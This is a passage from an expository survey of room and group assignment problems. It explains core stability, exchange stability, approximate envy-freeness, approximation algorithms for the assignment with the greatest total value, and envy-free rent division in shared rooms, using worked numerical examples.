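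Allowing a fixed number of extra friends instead of a factor does not help much either. Suppose 80 people form ten circles of eight mutual friends, and the officer must divide them into nine groups of eight or nine. No group is large enough to hold six members from each of two circles, so at most nine circles can have six or more members together. At least one circle therefore has no more than five members in any group. Each of its members has at most four friends in their own group and would have seven if the circle lived together, a gain of at least three. In larger examples of this kind, the gain grows to about half the number of groups.

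Li and colleagues prove that if the groups are large enough (n at least k² + k), an assignment that separates the fewest friends is in the core up to a factor of 2k − 1. They also give a fast exchange-based algorithm that finds an assignment with the same guarantee.

The factor comes from counting a student's friends. Suppose a student has u friends in their own group, where u is at least 1, and at most u + 1 in each other group. The student then has at most (k − 1)(u + 1) + u friends, which is no more than (2k − 1)u, so no blocking group could offer enough. If a member of a blocking group had more than u + 1 friends in another group, an exchange would separate fewer friends. The remaining case is a blocking group whose members all have no friends in their current groups. The size condition makes each group larger than k, so two members of the blocking group must already share a room, and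 another exchange would separate fewer friends.

For three groups, the condition requires 12 people and the factor is 5. For ten groups, it requires 110 people and the factor is 19, so a student with one friend could complain only if offered 20 friends. A dormitory with 100 double rooms would need 10,100 students to meet the condition, so the result is of little use to a housing officer. It may be useful for dividing a year group into a few large classes.

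### When only the mix of types matters

In Boehmer and Elkind's model, people care only about the mix of two types of people in their room. When every room is a double, there is always an assignment that is in the core, exchange-stable and Pareto optimal.

This guarantee can already fail with rooms for four. Suppose four juniors and four seniors share two such rooms. Three of the juniors like an even mix of two juniors and two seniors best, and a room of juniors second best. The fourth likes a room of juniors best, and would rather be the only junior than live in an even mix. The seniors prefer one junior in the room to two, and two to none.

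| How the juniors are divided | Blocking group |
|---|---|
| Two in each room | The fourth junior and three seniors |
| Three in one room and one in the other | All four juniors |
| Four in one room | Two of the first three juniors and two seniors |

Deciding whether a core assignment exists is NP-complete when the room size can be any number, but Boehmer and Elkind give a method that is fast for small rooms. If people only approve or disapprove of each mix, the officer can easily find a core assignment by taking each mix in turn and filling as many rooms with it as possible, using only people who approve of it. The remaining people can go anywhere, because no group of them could fill a room with a mix they all approve of.

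### Exchanges and moves by one person

If groups cannot leave, the officer may care more about exchanges. According to Levinger and colleagues, Bilò, Monaco and Moscardelli define three kinds of exchange-based stability for groups whose sizes are all fixed in advance, where the usual kinds of move are impossible.

When values are symmetric and additive, repeated swaps lead to a two-person stable assignment in rooms of any size. This is because every swap still raises the score used earlier for double rooms, which counts the value of each pair of roommates once.

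The example of the couple shows how much exchange stability differs from the core. The assignment abd|cef has the highest total, 23 when each pair is counted once, so no two people both want to exchange places. Agents a, b and c would all like c to replace d, which is enough to exclude the assignment from the core. It is still exchange stable because d would drop from 6 to 2 and refuses to swap.

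A person can move alone if another room has a free bed. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, study such moves when every group has a minimum and a maximum size. They require the group the person joins to stay within the maximum, and consider separately whether the group left behind must still meet the minimum.

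If a move must leave every group within the size limits, symmetric values guarantee a stable assignment, because each move raises the total value that roommates place on one another. Without that rule, stability can be impossible even when a move also needs the consent of everyone in both groups. Suppose four people must form groups of two or three, and one popular person is friends with the other three, who are not friends with each other. The only possible division is into two pairs. Either person in the other pair can then join the popular person's pair. Both of them gain a friend and nobody loses one, but the move leaves one person alone, below the minimum group size. If the housing office forbids such moves, every division into pairs is stable.

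### A fixed number of cabins

All these tests assume that people accept being in a group. In *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*, Schierreich and Schlotter (2026) ask only whether the officer can avoid putting anyone in a group they would find worse than being alone. Their example is a summer camp with a fixed number of cabins, where each child regards every other child as a friend, an enemy or neither. With enough cabins, the officer could give every child their own, but with a fixed number, even this weak requirement can be hard to satisfy.

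If children care first about avoiding enemies, two children cannot share a cabin if either regards the other as an enemy. This is the graph colouring problem, with cabins as the colours. It is easy with two cabins, because once the officer places one child, that child's enemies must go in the other cabin, their enemies in the first, and so on. With three cabins, it is NP-complete even if every child has just four enemies.

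If children care first about having friends, one friend in the cabin makes up for any number of enemies, so a child is content with at least one friend or no enemies there. This condition is easier to satisfy but makes the officer's problem harder, since the problem is now NP-complete even for two cabins and mutual feelings. Placing one child no longer determines where that child's enemies must go, because a friend might make the same cabin acceptable. The problem becomes easy again if each cabin holds at most two children, but is NP-complete with cabins for three.

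## Approximate envy-freeness in rooms for three or more

The core protects groups of people who would all gain by living together. It does little for a student whom no such group wants, even if that student would be much better off in someone else's place. Envy-freeness protects each student separately, but an envy-free assignment may not exist, and once rooms hold three people it is hard to find out whether one does. Several researchers have therefore studied how much envy an officer has to accept.

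Suppose the rooms are identical, so people care only about who their roommates are, and n people must form k groups whose sizes differ by at most one. Unless stated otherwise, friendships are mutual and count equally, so a person's utility is the number of friends in their group.

### Four ways to allow a little envy

Li and colleagues limit how much anyone could gain. An assignment is envy-free up to r, or EF-r, if no agent would gain more than r by taking another's place. For every i and j in different rooms, this means

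u(i) ≥ (sum of w(i, k) over j's roommates k) − r.

EF-0 is ordinary envy-freeness. When all friendships count equally, r is a number of friends. If someone has one friend in their room and could have four by taking another person's place, the assignment is EF-3 at best.

Deligkas and colleagues also consider friendships with different values. A fixed r is then less useful, because a gain of 1 is large for someone who values friends at 1 or 2 and tiny for someone who values them at 100. They adapt three conditions from the division of goods, where a person compares bundles after leaving out one item. Here, agent i imagines taking j's place and then ignores one of the new roommates:

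- EF1 requires that i's envy disappears for at least one choice of the ignored roommate. The best choice is the one i values most.
- EFX requires that it disappears whichever friend i ignores, including the one i values least.
- EFX0 requires that it disappears whichever roommate i ignores, including one who is worth nothing to i.

Envy-freeness implies EFX0, which implies EFX, which implies EF1. A small example shows that all four conditions differ. Six people share two three-person rooms, and agent a's roommates are worth 1 to a in total. The table gives four possibilities for the people in the other room and shows which conditions hold for a in each.

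| Values of the other three to a | Envy-free | EFX0 | EFX | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 0, 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 1, 0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2, 2, 0 | No | No | No | No |

In the second row, a could replace one stranger and live with the friend and the other stranger. Ignoring the friend leaves 0, but ignoring the stranger leaves 2, which is more than a has now. In the third row, a could replace the stranger and live with both friends. Ignoring the better friend leaves 1, which a already has, while ignoring the other friend leaves 2.

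When all friendships count equally, EF1 and EFX are both equivalent to EF-1. EFX0 is stricter because an agent can gain a friend only if all the new roommates would be the agent's friends. That restriction seems odd, and Deligkas and colleagues introduce EFX partly because ignoring a non-friend may be counter-intuitive.

Every assignment to double rooms satisfies EF1, EFX and EFX0, because ignoring the only new roommate leaves nothing to envy. The numerical version, EF-1, can fail even in double rooms. In the running example, agent c's value would rise from 1 to 3 if c took b's place in ab|cd, so that pairing is EF1 but not EF-1.

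### Why one friend is not always enough

Li and colleagues prove that an officer cannot always limit everyone's possible gain to one friend. In their example, the officer must split nine people into a group of four and a group of five. The nine come from three classes of three, and each person is friends with everyone outside their class and with neither classmate.

With only three classes, the group of four must contain two classmates. Suppose the third classmate is in the other group. Then each of the two has two friends in their own group and four in the other, so either would have four friends instead of two by taking the third classmate's place.

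The envy is greater if all three classmates are in the group of four. Each has one friend there and five in the other group, so taking anyone's place in the other group would give them four friends, a gain of three.

Every split therefore leaves somebody who would gain at least two friends. If the group of four has two people from one class and one from each of the others, nobody would gain more than two. Li and colleagues note that the example also rules out EF-1 when the officer can choose the sizes of the two groups, so unequal group sizes do not cause the problem.

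### Spreading friends evenly

Nobody would be envious if each person's friends were spread equally across the groups. Discrepancy theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how to colour a set of objects so that the colours are split as evenly as possible within each of many overlapping subsets. Li and colleagues treat the people as the objects and the k groups as the colours. Each person's friends form one subset.

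Suppose a person has 30 friends and there are three groups. A perfectly even colouring would put ten friends in each. If no count is off by more than D, the person has at least 10 − D friends in their own group and at most 10 + D in any other, so they would gain at most 2D by taking someone's place. The same is true for everyone else, and the assignment is EF-2D. A known theorem guarantees a colouring in which D is at most of order

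√((n/k) log k),

and a fast algorithm finds one.

The resulting groups may have different sizes, so Li and colleagues add one more subset, which contains everybody. The colouring must then split the whole population almost evenly too, so the officer can equalize the groups by moving on the order of D people. This changes the number of friends anyone has in any group by at most the same order. The people who move are not much worse off, because their friends were already spread evenly over all the groups. The final assignment is EF-r, with r still of order √((n/k) log k).

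Since n/k is the size of a group, this is a good guarantee for large groups. For two groups of 5,000, the formula gives about 59, times an unspecified constant. It is no help for rooms of three, because the formula gives about 3.7 with 100 such rooms, and nobody with two roommates can gain more than two friends.

The method also does more than fairness requires. An even colouring prevents people from having many more friends in their own group than elsewhere, even though this would cause no envy. Some families of subsets cannot be coloured with a discrepancy much below √(n/k), so a better general theorem about colourings could improve the bound only slightly. A method that allowed people to have extra friends in their own group might improve it much more.

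Shah and Viswanathan keep the idea of spreading friends evenly but get a bound that does not grow with the total number of people. If nobody has more than Δ friends, r can be of order

√((Δ/k) log(kΔ)) + log(kΔ).

They first divide the people into arbitrary blocks of k and randomly send the members of each block to k different groups. Any people left over also go to different groups. The group sizes then differ by at most one, and on average everyone has 1/k of their friends in each group. A large departure from this average is unlikely for any one person, but in a big enough population it will almost certainly happen to somebody.

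To get round this, the proof uses the Lovász local lemma, which shows that a set of unlikely events can all be avoided at once if each depends on only a few of the others. Whether one person's friends end up badly spread depends only on the blocks containing those friends, so this event depends on the corresponding events for at most kΔ² other people, however large the population is. Some outcome therefore spreads everyone's friends well, and a fast randomized algorithm finds it.

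Shah and Viswanathan use a slightly stricter definition of envy, in which an agent imagines joining another group without replacing anyone, so their bound also holds for the usual definition. However, the constants are large. Nobody can gain more than Δ friends, so the bound is useful only when it is below Δ. For two groups, the values in their proof achieve this only if somebody has about 190 friends or more. They see no reason to think their bound is the best possible.

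### Would a gain of two friends always be enough?

These bounds are far from the nine-person example, which shows only that r must sometimes be 2. Li and colleagues conjecture that an EF-2 assignment always exists, for any number of groups. This is obvious in rooms for three, since nobody has more than two roommates, so the first nontrivial case is rooms for four. The conjecture still appears to be open.

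The conjecture is true for two groups if the officer can choose their sizes. Li and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Stiebitz, which guarantees a split where anyone with d friends has at least (d − 1)/2 of them, rounded down, in their own group. Someone with six friends, for example, has at least two in their own group and at most four in the other. Nobody would therefore gain more than two friends by switching groups, and a fast algorithm finds the split.

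This does not help much with a dormitory, because the two groups may have very different sizes. The argument also does not extend to three or more groups. With k groups, a similar theorem guarantees each person roughly 1/k of their friends in their own group, but all their other friends could be together in one other group.

For two groups of equal size, Agarwal and colleagues prove the conjecture when nobody has more than four friends. They show that it is enough for everyone with three or more friends to have at least one of them in their own group. A person with four friends then has at most three in the other group, so they can gain at most two. People with one or two friends cannot gain more than two in any case. If some people have more than four friends, the same method gives EF-(Δ − 2).

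Their algorithm starts with friendship graphs that stay connected when any one person is removed. The officer can number the people in such a graph so that everyone except the first has a friend with a lower number, and everyone except the last has a friend with a higher number. If the officer then splits the list into two parts of at least two people each, everyone has a friend in their own part. Other connected graphs consist of pieces like this, joined at single people, and the algorithm works through them piece by piece. Its running time is proportional to the total number of people and friendships.

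Agarwal and colleagues also find EF-2 assignments for any number of groups when people are points on a square grid and are friends only with their neighbours. Their definition of envy is again a little stricter than the usual one, because someone in a larger group can imagine moving into a smaller group without replacing anybody.

### Friendship graphs without rings

The nine-person example depends on a friendship graph with many rings. Deligkas and colleagues prove that an EFX assignment, which is also EF1, always exists when the graph has no rings, even if friendships have different values. The same theorem guarantees maximin shares on these graphs, and a fast algorithm finds the assignment when values are additive. According to McKay and colleagues, Li and colleagues had already found a fast method for EF1 on such graphs when all friendships count equally.

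EFX0 assignments may not exist even on very simple graphs. Suppose one popular person is friends with five others, who are not friends with each other, and the six must share two rooms for three. The popular person lives with two of the five, and each of the remaining three would gain a friend by taking the place of one of those two. The assignment is EFX, because the popular person is their only friend and they would have no envy if they ignored that person. It is not EFX0, because they could instead ignore the other new roommate, who is a stranger, and still gain a friend. The same is true of every assignment, since the popular person always lives with exactly two of the five.

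Deligkas and colleagues show that deciding whether an envy-free or EFX0 assignment exists is NP-complete on graphs without rings, even if all friendships count equally and nobody is more than two steps from one central person. The bin packing argument for proportional shares also works here if the groups are large enough.

Chains are easier when all friendships count equally. An EFX0 assignment then always exists, and an envy-free one exists unless some groups have one member and others have two. If friendships in a chain can have different values, deciding whether an assignment of either kind exists is again NP-complete.

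If the graph has rings and friendships can have different values, deciding whether even an EF1 assignment exists is NP-complete, and this holds with just two groups. Deligkas and colleagues again prove this using the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two halves of the same length and total, where the numbers are similar in size and have an even total. They represent each number by a person, then add two popular people and two fillers. The popular people are friends with each other and with everyone else, and there are no other friendships. A popular person values each person who represents a number at that number, and each filler at 1. Everyone values a popular person at half the total of the list.

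In an EF1 assignment, the two popular people must be in different groups. If they were together, people in the other group would have no friends in their own group and two in the popular people's group, so they would still envy that group after ignoring one of the two. The fillers must also be in different groups, because otherwise one popular person would be with too few of the number people.

Suppose one popular person takes the filler's place in the other group and ignores the other popular person, who is the most valuable friend there. The remaining friends' value is the total of the numbers in that group. Under EF1, this total can exceed the total in the first popular person's own group by at most 1, the value of their own group's filler. The same applies in the other direction, so the totals differ by at most 1. Since the whole list has an even total, the difference must be even and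 is therefore 0. An EF1 assignment exists exactly when the list can be split as required.

This proof depends on friendships having different values, so it does not settle how hard EF1 is when all friendships count equally. When they do count equally, Deligkas and colleagues' algorithm for groups with a few well-connected people works for ordinary envy-freeness, EF1, EFX and EFX0. They also give an algorithm for all four conditions that is fast when the number of groups is small and the friendship graph is close to having no rings.

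### Whose consent counts in rooms for three

A limit of two friends has no effect in rooms for three, so an officer choosing between assignments there can use justified envy instead, which counts i's envy of j only if both of j's roommates would rather live with i than with j. McKay and colleagues also define weakly justified envy, which requires only that neither of those roommates would be worse off with i in place of j. Neither definition requires the consent of j or of i's current roommates.

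In one of their examples, agent 1 values its two roommates at 4 and 1. If it took agent 4's place, it would live with agents 5 and 6, whom it values at 3 each. Agent 6 would welcome the change because it values agent 1 at 3 and agent 4 at 2, but agent 5 would be indifferent because it values both at 2. Agent 1's envy is therefore weakly justified but not justified.

When nobody has more than two friends, the friendship graph consists of chains, rings and possibly people without friends (loners). The fast algorithm for ordinary envy in this case relies on the fact that an assignment is envy-free exactly when everyone who has a friend lives with one. Someone living apart from all their friends would gain by taking the place of a friend's roommate. Someone living with a friend has at most one other friend elsewhere, so no swap would give them more friends to live with.

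A chain or ring of three, six or nine people can be cut into threes. A chain or ring of two, five or eight leaves a pair, which needs a loner to fill its room. One of four, seven or ten must leave two pairs, which need two loners. An envy-free assignment exists exactly when there are enough loners. For example, a chain of four and a ring of five need three loners in total.

Counting only weakly justified envy removes most of these failures, but not all. Suppose nine people form two rings of four, with one loner. The test for ordinary envy requires four loners, so some envy is unavoidable. Some weakly justified envy is unavoidable too.

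To see why, suppose first that three people from the same ring share a room. The ring's fourth member is friends with two of them but lives with neither. That person would gain two friends as roommates by replacing the third occupant, and the two friends would not mind, because they are friends with both the third occupant and the replacement.

Now suppose that no room contains three people from the same ring. The two rooms without the loner each hold three ring members, an odd number, so the rings cannot both be split into pairs. One ring must therefore have two members in one room and one in each of the others. The two who live apart from the rest of their ring have no friends in their rooms. The two who live together share their room with an outsider who is not a friend of either. Either separated member would gain at least one friend by taking the outsider's place, and the two who live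 there would lose nothing.

McKay and colleagues prove that when nobody has more than two friends, the only exceptions are groups like this one, with two or more rings of four and a single loner. They give a fast algorithm for every other case. If people may have three friends, deciding whether an assignment without weakly justified envy exists is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary envy.

Justified envy is easier to avoid. If i's envy of j is justified, then i and the two roommates of j would all gain by living together, so they form a blocking group. An assignment in the core therefore has no justified envy, and McKay and Manlove's algorithm finds a core assignment when friendships are mutual and all count equally. If yes-or-no friendships need not be mutual, the core can be empty, but an assignment without justified envy still always exists.

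That guarantee fails once an agent can value one friend more than another. Suppose five people sit in a circle, and each values the person two places to the left at 2, the other three at 1, and a sixth person at 0. The six must share two rooms for three. The sixth person has two roommates from the circle, each of whom is somebody's favourite. Favourites in this circle are never mutual, so at least one of the two is the favourite of someone in the other room. That person values their current roommates at 1 each, so taking the sixth person's place would raise their total from 2 to 3. Both new roommates would also prefer them to the sixth person.

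Such an example is much harder to find with symmetric values. McKay and colleagues could not construct one by hand, but a random computer search led them to one with twelve people and values from 0 to 6. The table shows their results for all three kinds of envy in rooms for three.

| Envy that counts | Values | Can the officer always avoid it? | Finding an assignment without it |
|---|---|---|---|
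| Ordinary or weakly justified | Mutual friendships, at most two each | No | Fast |
| Ordinary or weakly justified | Mutual friendships, at most three each | No | NP-hard |
| Justified | Yes-or-no, mutual or not | Yes | Fast |
| Justified | 0, 1 or 2, not always symmetric | No | NP-hard |
| Justified | Symmetric, from 0 to 6 | No | NP-hard |

McKay and colleagues leave open whether justified envy can always be avoided when values are symmetric and can only be 0, 1 or 2. They also expect their hardness results to extend to rooms for four or more, but have not proved this.

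## Finding the assignment with the greatest total value

The tests so far check whether any individual or group has a complaint. An officer could instead look for the assignment with the greatest total value, summed over everybody, which is also a common starting point for setting rents. Most work on this problem is again about double rooms, with 2n agents and n rooms.

### Two easy problems and a hard one

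If students care only about rooms, the officer can treat each double room as two beds and match students to beds. If they care only about roommates, the officer draws a line between every two students, labels it with the sum of the values they place on each other, and picks the set of lines with the greatest total, no two of which share a student. In the running example, the line between a and b is worth 5 and the line between c and d is worth 4, so ab|cd has a total of 9. Fast algorithms solve both of these matching problems exactly.

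When agents care about both their roommate and their room, each choice matches two agents with a room. Chan and colleagues proved that finding the assignment with the greatest total value is then NP-hard.

Finding the greatest total is at least as hard as dividing a group into threes who are all friends, which is NP-complete even when the people come from three classes of size n and nobody has a friend in their own class. To convert that problem into room assignment, turn the members of one class into rooms, and let each remaining person value a room or roommate at 1 if the two were friends and 0 otherwise. Under additive utility, a room contributes at most 4, when its occupants are friends and both like the room. The total therefore reaches 4n exactly when the original group can be divided into threes who are all friends, so a fast way to find the greatest total would also solve the original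 problem. The same argument works for Leontief utility, where the highest possible total is 2n.

### Guaranteeing two thirds of the maximum

Chan and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that, under additive utility, always finds an assignment with at least two thirds of the greatest total value. One way to get this guarantee is to solve the two easy problems and combine the answers.

Let R be the greatest possible total room value, ignoring roommates, and let P be the greatest possible total roommate value, ignoring rooms. No assignment can be worth more than P + R, since its room values add up to at most R and its roommate values to at most P. The officer makes two assignments and keeps the one worth more.

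The first assignment gives everyone the room they have in the best room matching. It is worth at least R, because roommates can only add to the total.

The second assignment keeps the best pairs and finds rooms for them. Suppose i and j are a pair, and the best room matching puts i in room r and j in room s. The officer draws a line between r and s, and does the same for every other pair. Each room has two occupants in the room matching, so two line ends meet there and the lines form closed loops. The officer can move all the pairs in a loop in either direction, so that each room receives one pair. Each pair moves to one member's matched room in one direction and the other member's in the opposite direction. The two directions together therefore include every matched room value in the loop, and the better one keeps at least half. A pair whose members already have the same room stays there.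 The second assignment is therefore worth at least P + R/2.

If R is at least two thirds of P + R, the first assignment is good enough. If not, R/2 is less than a third of P + R, so P + R/2 is more than two thirds of P + R.

For example, suppose agents a, b, c and d must share two double rooms, East and West. Agents a and b value each other at 3. The agents in each of the pairs cd, ad and bc value each other at 2, and those in ac and bd value each other at 0. Agent a values East at 10, b values West at 10, c values East at 1, and all other room values are 0.

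| Assignment | East | West | Room values | Roommate values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rooms | a and c | b and d | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Best pairs, then rooms | c and d | a and b | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Greatest total | a and d | b and c | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The method gives 21, which is 75% of the maximum. An officer who did not know the maximum could still work out that it is at most P + R = 31, so 21 is at least about 68% of it.

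Exchanging two students whenever this raises the total improves the result with little computation. In the example, exchanging c and d in the first assignment, or a and c in the second, gives the maximum of 28. In a larger dormitory, the exchanges may stop before the total reaches the maximum.

### Why the method fails under Leontief utility

The argument depends on splitting the total value into a room part and a roommate part. This split is impossible under Leontief utility, because a good room is worth nothing without a good roommate.

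Suppose four students answer yes or no. Agent a wants to live with b and likes East. Agent b likes West but doesn't want to live with anyone. Agent c wants to live with a, agent d wants to live with b, and both dislike the two rooms equally, answering no to each. The best pairs are ac and bd, and the best room matching puts a in East and b in West. With additive utility, putting a and c in East and b and d in West gives the maximum total of 4.

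With Leontief utility, the same assignment is worth 0 because no agent has both a room they like and a roommate they want. Agents a and b have only the room, and c and d have only the roommate. Filling the other beds differently in the room matching or moving the pairs to different rooms does not raise the total. If a and b shared East, a would have both and the total would be 1, so the method cannot guarantee any fraction of the maximum. *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* shows that Chan and colleagues' algorithm can also end with a total of 0 in this setting.

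### Choosing the best triple first

A greedy method works for any utility, as long as no value is negative. The officer lists every triple of two agents and a room, and works out the total value the two agents would get in that room. He or she then picks the most valuable triple, crosses off every triple that shares an agent or a room with it, and repeats.

*Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* proves that the greedy assignment has at least one third of the greatest total value. The proof compares it with a best assignment, meaning one with the greatest total. When the officer picks agents i and j and room r, the choice rules out at most three triples of the best assignment, those that contain i, j or r. Any of these that were still available are worth no more than the chosen triple, or the officer would have picked them first. Each triple of the best assignment is first ruled out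 by some greedy choice, so the best total is at most three times the greedy total.

Taziki and Zenklusen (2026) point out in *Improved Approximation for Weighted k-Set Packing via a Simple Two-Phase Approach* that a greedy method can do this badly when choosing among sets in general. It can also do this badly with rooms and additive utility. Suppose i and j value each other at 50, as do i and k, and j and l. Agents i and j each value room r at 1, agents m and n each value it at 50, and all other values are 0. The greedy method puts i and j in room r for a total of 102, and no remaining assignment adds value. Putting m and n in room r, and i with k and j with l in other rooms, would give 300.

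*Rent Division with Picky Roommates* adds a step after the greedy method. This step keeps the same pairs but reassigns them to rooms so that the total value is as high as possible for those pairs. In the East and West example, a and b are worth 16 in either room. If the greedy method puts them in East, the total is 20, and the extra step moves them to West, which raises the total to 21. The step cannot reach 28, because that would require separating a and b.

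### Set packing

The officer's list of triples is also an instance of weighted 3-set packing, the problem of choosing non-overlapping sets, each with at most three items, to maximize their total value. A dormitory with 100 double rooms has 1.99 million triples. If an algorithm leaves some students without a room, the officer can fill the remaining beds in any way without lowering the total. Any guarantee for set packing therefore also applies to room assignment, however students combine the two values, and even if a roommate is worth more in one room than in another.

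*Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* uses this translation to guarantee 55.9% of the maximum. The figure follows from *An Improved Approximation for Maximum Weighted k-Set Packing*, in which Thiery and Ward (2023) proved that the maximum is at most 1.786 times the value their algorithm finds. Tong and Xu (2026) lowered the factor to 1.6908 in *Breaking the √3 Barrier for Maximum Weighted 3-Set Packing*, raising the guarantee to 59%. A month later, Wang, Yu and Yu (2026) showed in *A (3/2+ε)-Approximation for Weighted 3-Set Packing* that the factor can be made arbitrarily close to 1.5. The guarantee for any utility without negative values is now just short of the two thirds that Chan and colleagues reached for additive utility.

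These algorithms repeatedly insert a few new triples and remove the ones they overlap. In the first phase, Wang and colleagues raise each triple's value to the power 12/7 and accept an exchange only if it increases the sum of these powers. This gives valuable triples extra weight, which makes a stronger guarantee possible but can block a useful exchange. In their example, a triple worth 16 overlaps three separate triples worth 6 each. Replacing it would raise the total value from 16 to 18 but lower the sum of the powers from about 116 to 65. A second phase therefore uses the original values and looks for exchanges that insert at most three triples and raise the total.

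The method is not practical for a dormitory. To guarantee 57% of the maximum (a factor of 1.75), the first phase in Wang and colleagues' theorem checks exchanges that insert up to 255 triples, but a dormitory with 100 rooms can hold only 100 triples.

### Exact search

For a small house, the officer can find the assignment with the greatest total value. *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* gives an exact method, based on set packing, whose running time grows roughly as 8.097^n, where n is the number of rooms. For ten rooms, 8.097^n is about 1.2 billion.

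A table does better when all the rooms are doubles. The officer takes the rooms in a fixed order and records the value of putting each pair of students in the first. For each set of four students, the officer then finds the best total for the first two rooms by trying each pair in the second room and looking up the value of the other two in the first. The officer continues with sets of six, eight and so on. Ten rooms take about 25 million look-ups, which a computer can do in moments, but 20 rooms take more than 100 trillion.

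### A limit on fast methods

Under Leontief utility, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the maximum unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* proves this even when values are binary and symmetric. With binary values, the total counts only students who have both a friend as a roommate and a room they like, so an assignment with many friendships and many liked rooms can still have a low total.

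It is unclear how close to the maximum a fast method could get. Tong and Xu cite Chlebík and Chlebíková's result that guaranteeing more than 94/95 of the maximum is NP-hard for three-dimensional matching, a special case of set packing in which each set takes one item from each of three groups. If the limit for rooms is similar, it is still far above the present guarantee of nearly two thirds.

### When students arrive one at a time

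All these methods need everyone's values at the start. Huzhang and colleagues study the case where an officer must give each student a bed on arrival and cannot move anyone later. The students arrive in random order. When a student arrives, the officer learns how much that student values each room, as well as the values between that student and everyone who has already arrived.

The officer puts the first n students in separate rooms. About the first fifth of them get random rooms, which gives the officer a sample of preferences. For each later student, the officer finds the best matching between the students who have arrived so far and all the rooms. The student gets the room from this matching if it is free, and a random free room otherwise.

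Every room now has one occupant. The officer repeats the procedure for the second half of the people, but adds to each room's value how much the newcomer and the occupant would each value living with the other.

Under additive utility, the result is worth on average at least 4% of the greatest total. Huzhang and colleagues show that each half of the procedure achieves about 16% of the value of the best matching available to it. They then compare the maximum with three matchings: the first half of the students to rooms, the second half to rooms, and the first half to the second half. Each of the best pairs is slightly more likely than not to be split between the halves, so on average at least half of P is kept. Allowing only one student per room also keeps at least half of R. The three matchings together are therefore worth at least half the maximum on average. The second half of the procedure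 has to account for two of these matchings at once, which halves the guarantee again, leaving a quarter of 16%, or 4%.

For rooms with three beds, the guarantee drops to about 1.2%. These figures apply to the worst possible set of preferences, so a typical dormitory may do much better. The assumption that students apply in random order may be a bigger problem in practice, since keen or well-organized students probably apply early.

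The officer must also know how many students will come. Huzhang and colleagues prove that without that number, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the greatest total value. Suppose only one room is worth anything, and each larger group of applicants includes someone who values it far more than anyone in the smaller groups does. At each stage, the students who have arrived so far could be the whole group, so the officer must have a reasonable chance of already having given the room to the one who values it most. With enough stages, these chances would add up to more than 1, which is impossible because the officer can give the room away only once.

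### What a high total can hide

Even an officer who finds the exact maximum may be unhappy with it. Suppose a and b each value living with the other at 5, as do c and d. Agents a and b each value East at 3, c values West at 3, and d values West at 4. Agent d also values living with a at 40. All other values are 0.

| Assignment | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b in East, c and d in West | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 33 |
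| b and c in East, a and d in West | 0 | 3 | 0 | 44 | 47 |

The second assignment has the greatest total, although a and c get nothing from it. Because agent d wants to live with a, this assignment separates both pairs of friends and puts a and c in the rooms they like less. If d had valued a at less than 26, the first assignment would have had the greatest total.

Both assignments are Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality alone does not require the officer to choose the second. The second is also not two-person stable, because a and c would both gain by swapping places, which would produce the first assignment.

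The officer could limit d's influence by scaling each student's values to add up to 100. The first assignment would then have the higher total, about 318 to 127. But d may have reported the 40 honestly, for example if d has a disability and a is the friend who helps at night. Scaling would shrink that value just as much as if d had made it up.

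## Sharing the rent as well as the rooms

If these four people pay rent, d can compensate the others for the second assignment. Compared with the first, a and c each lose 8 and b loses 5, while d gains 35. If the values are in money, d could pay the other three a total of 21, leaving them as well off as under the first assignment, and still be 14 better off. Having d pay may seem unfair if d needs a's help at night.

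In models of rent, such payments are part of what each person pays for their place. The rents must add up to a fixed total, and an agent's utility is the value of their place minus their rent. An assignment with rents is envy-free if nobody would gain by taking another person's place and paying that person's rent. Economists call this rental harmony. The models assume that an extra 50 a month matters equally to everyone, which is more plausible for a few friends with similar incomes than for a whole student body.

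### One person to a room

When everyone has their own room, envy-free rents always exist. Suppose agent i lives in room r. Agent i does not envy the person in room s if

p(r) − p(s) ≤ v(i, r) − v(i, s),

where p is the rent. In other words, room r may cost more than room s only up to the extra value that i places on it.

Rents can be envy-free only if the assignment has the greatest total value. If people moved to different rooms and paid the rents of those rooms, nobody would gain, because nobody was envious. The total rent would stay the same, so the total value could not rise.

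Conversely, any assignment with the greatest total value has envy-free rents. Each occupant sets a limit on how much more their room can cost than each other room. These limits conflict only if they add up to less than zero around some ring of rooms. Their sum is the total value the ring's occupants would lose if each moved to the next room, and it can't be negative because no move can raise a total that is already the greatest possible.

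To find the rents, the officer picks one room as a base and sets every other rent as far above the base as the limits allow. The officer then raises or lowers every rent by the same amount to reach the right total, which doesn't create envy.

Usually a range of rents is envy-free. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024) describes the website Spliddit, which solved more than 30,000 rent problems between 2014 and 2022. Spliddit chooses the envy-free rents that give the worst-off person the highest possible utility.

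Envy-free rents can be negative. Suppose two people rent two single rooms for 12 in total. The first person values the rooms at 20 and 0, and the second values them at 18 and 2. The first person gets the better room, and the second envies the first unless the worse room costs at least 16 less. The rents must therefore be at least 14 for the better room and at most −2 for the worse one. The first person might rather leave the worse room empty than pay someone to live in it.

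Abdulkadiroğlu, Sönmez and Ünver (2002), in *Room Assignment-Rent Division*, propose an auction that avoids negative rents whenever an envy-free division without them exists. It starts with equal rents, then raises the rents of rooms that too many people want and lowers the others until everyone can have a room they want.

### What goes wrong in shared rooms

Suppose the officer can charge each person in a shared room a separate rent. If i would gain 2 by taking j's place at the same rent, j must pay at least 2 more than i to keep i from envying j. But if j would lose only 1 by taking i's place at the same rent, j will envy i once the difference in rent exceeds 1. Rents can remove the envy between two people only if one person's gain is no greater than the other's loss.

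With single rooms, this always holds when the total value is as high as possible, because an exchange affects only the two people who move. In shared rooms, an exchange also affects the roommates they leave behind, so it can help i more than it hurts j and still lower the total.

In the running example, this makes envy-free rents impossible for every pairing.

| Pairing | Who would gain 2 | Who would lose only 1 |
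|---|---|---|
| ab\|cd | c, by taking b's place | b, by taking c's place |
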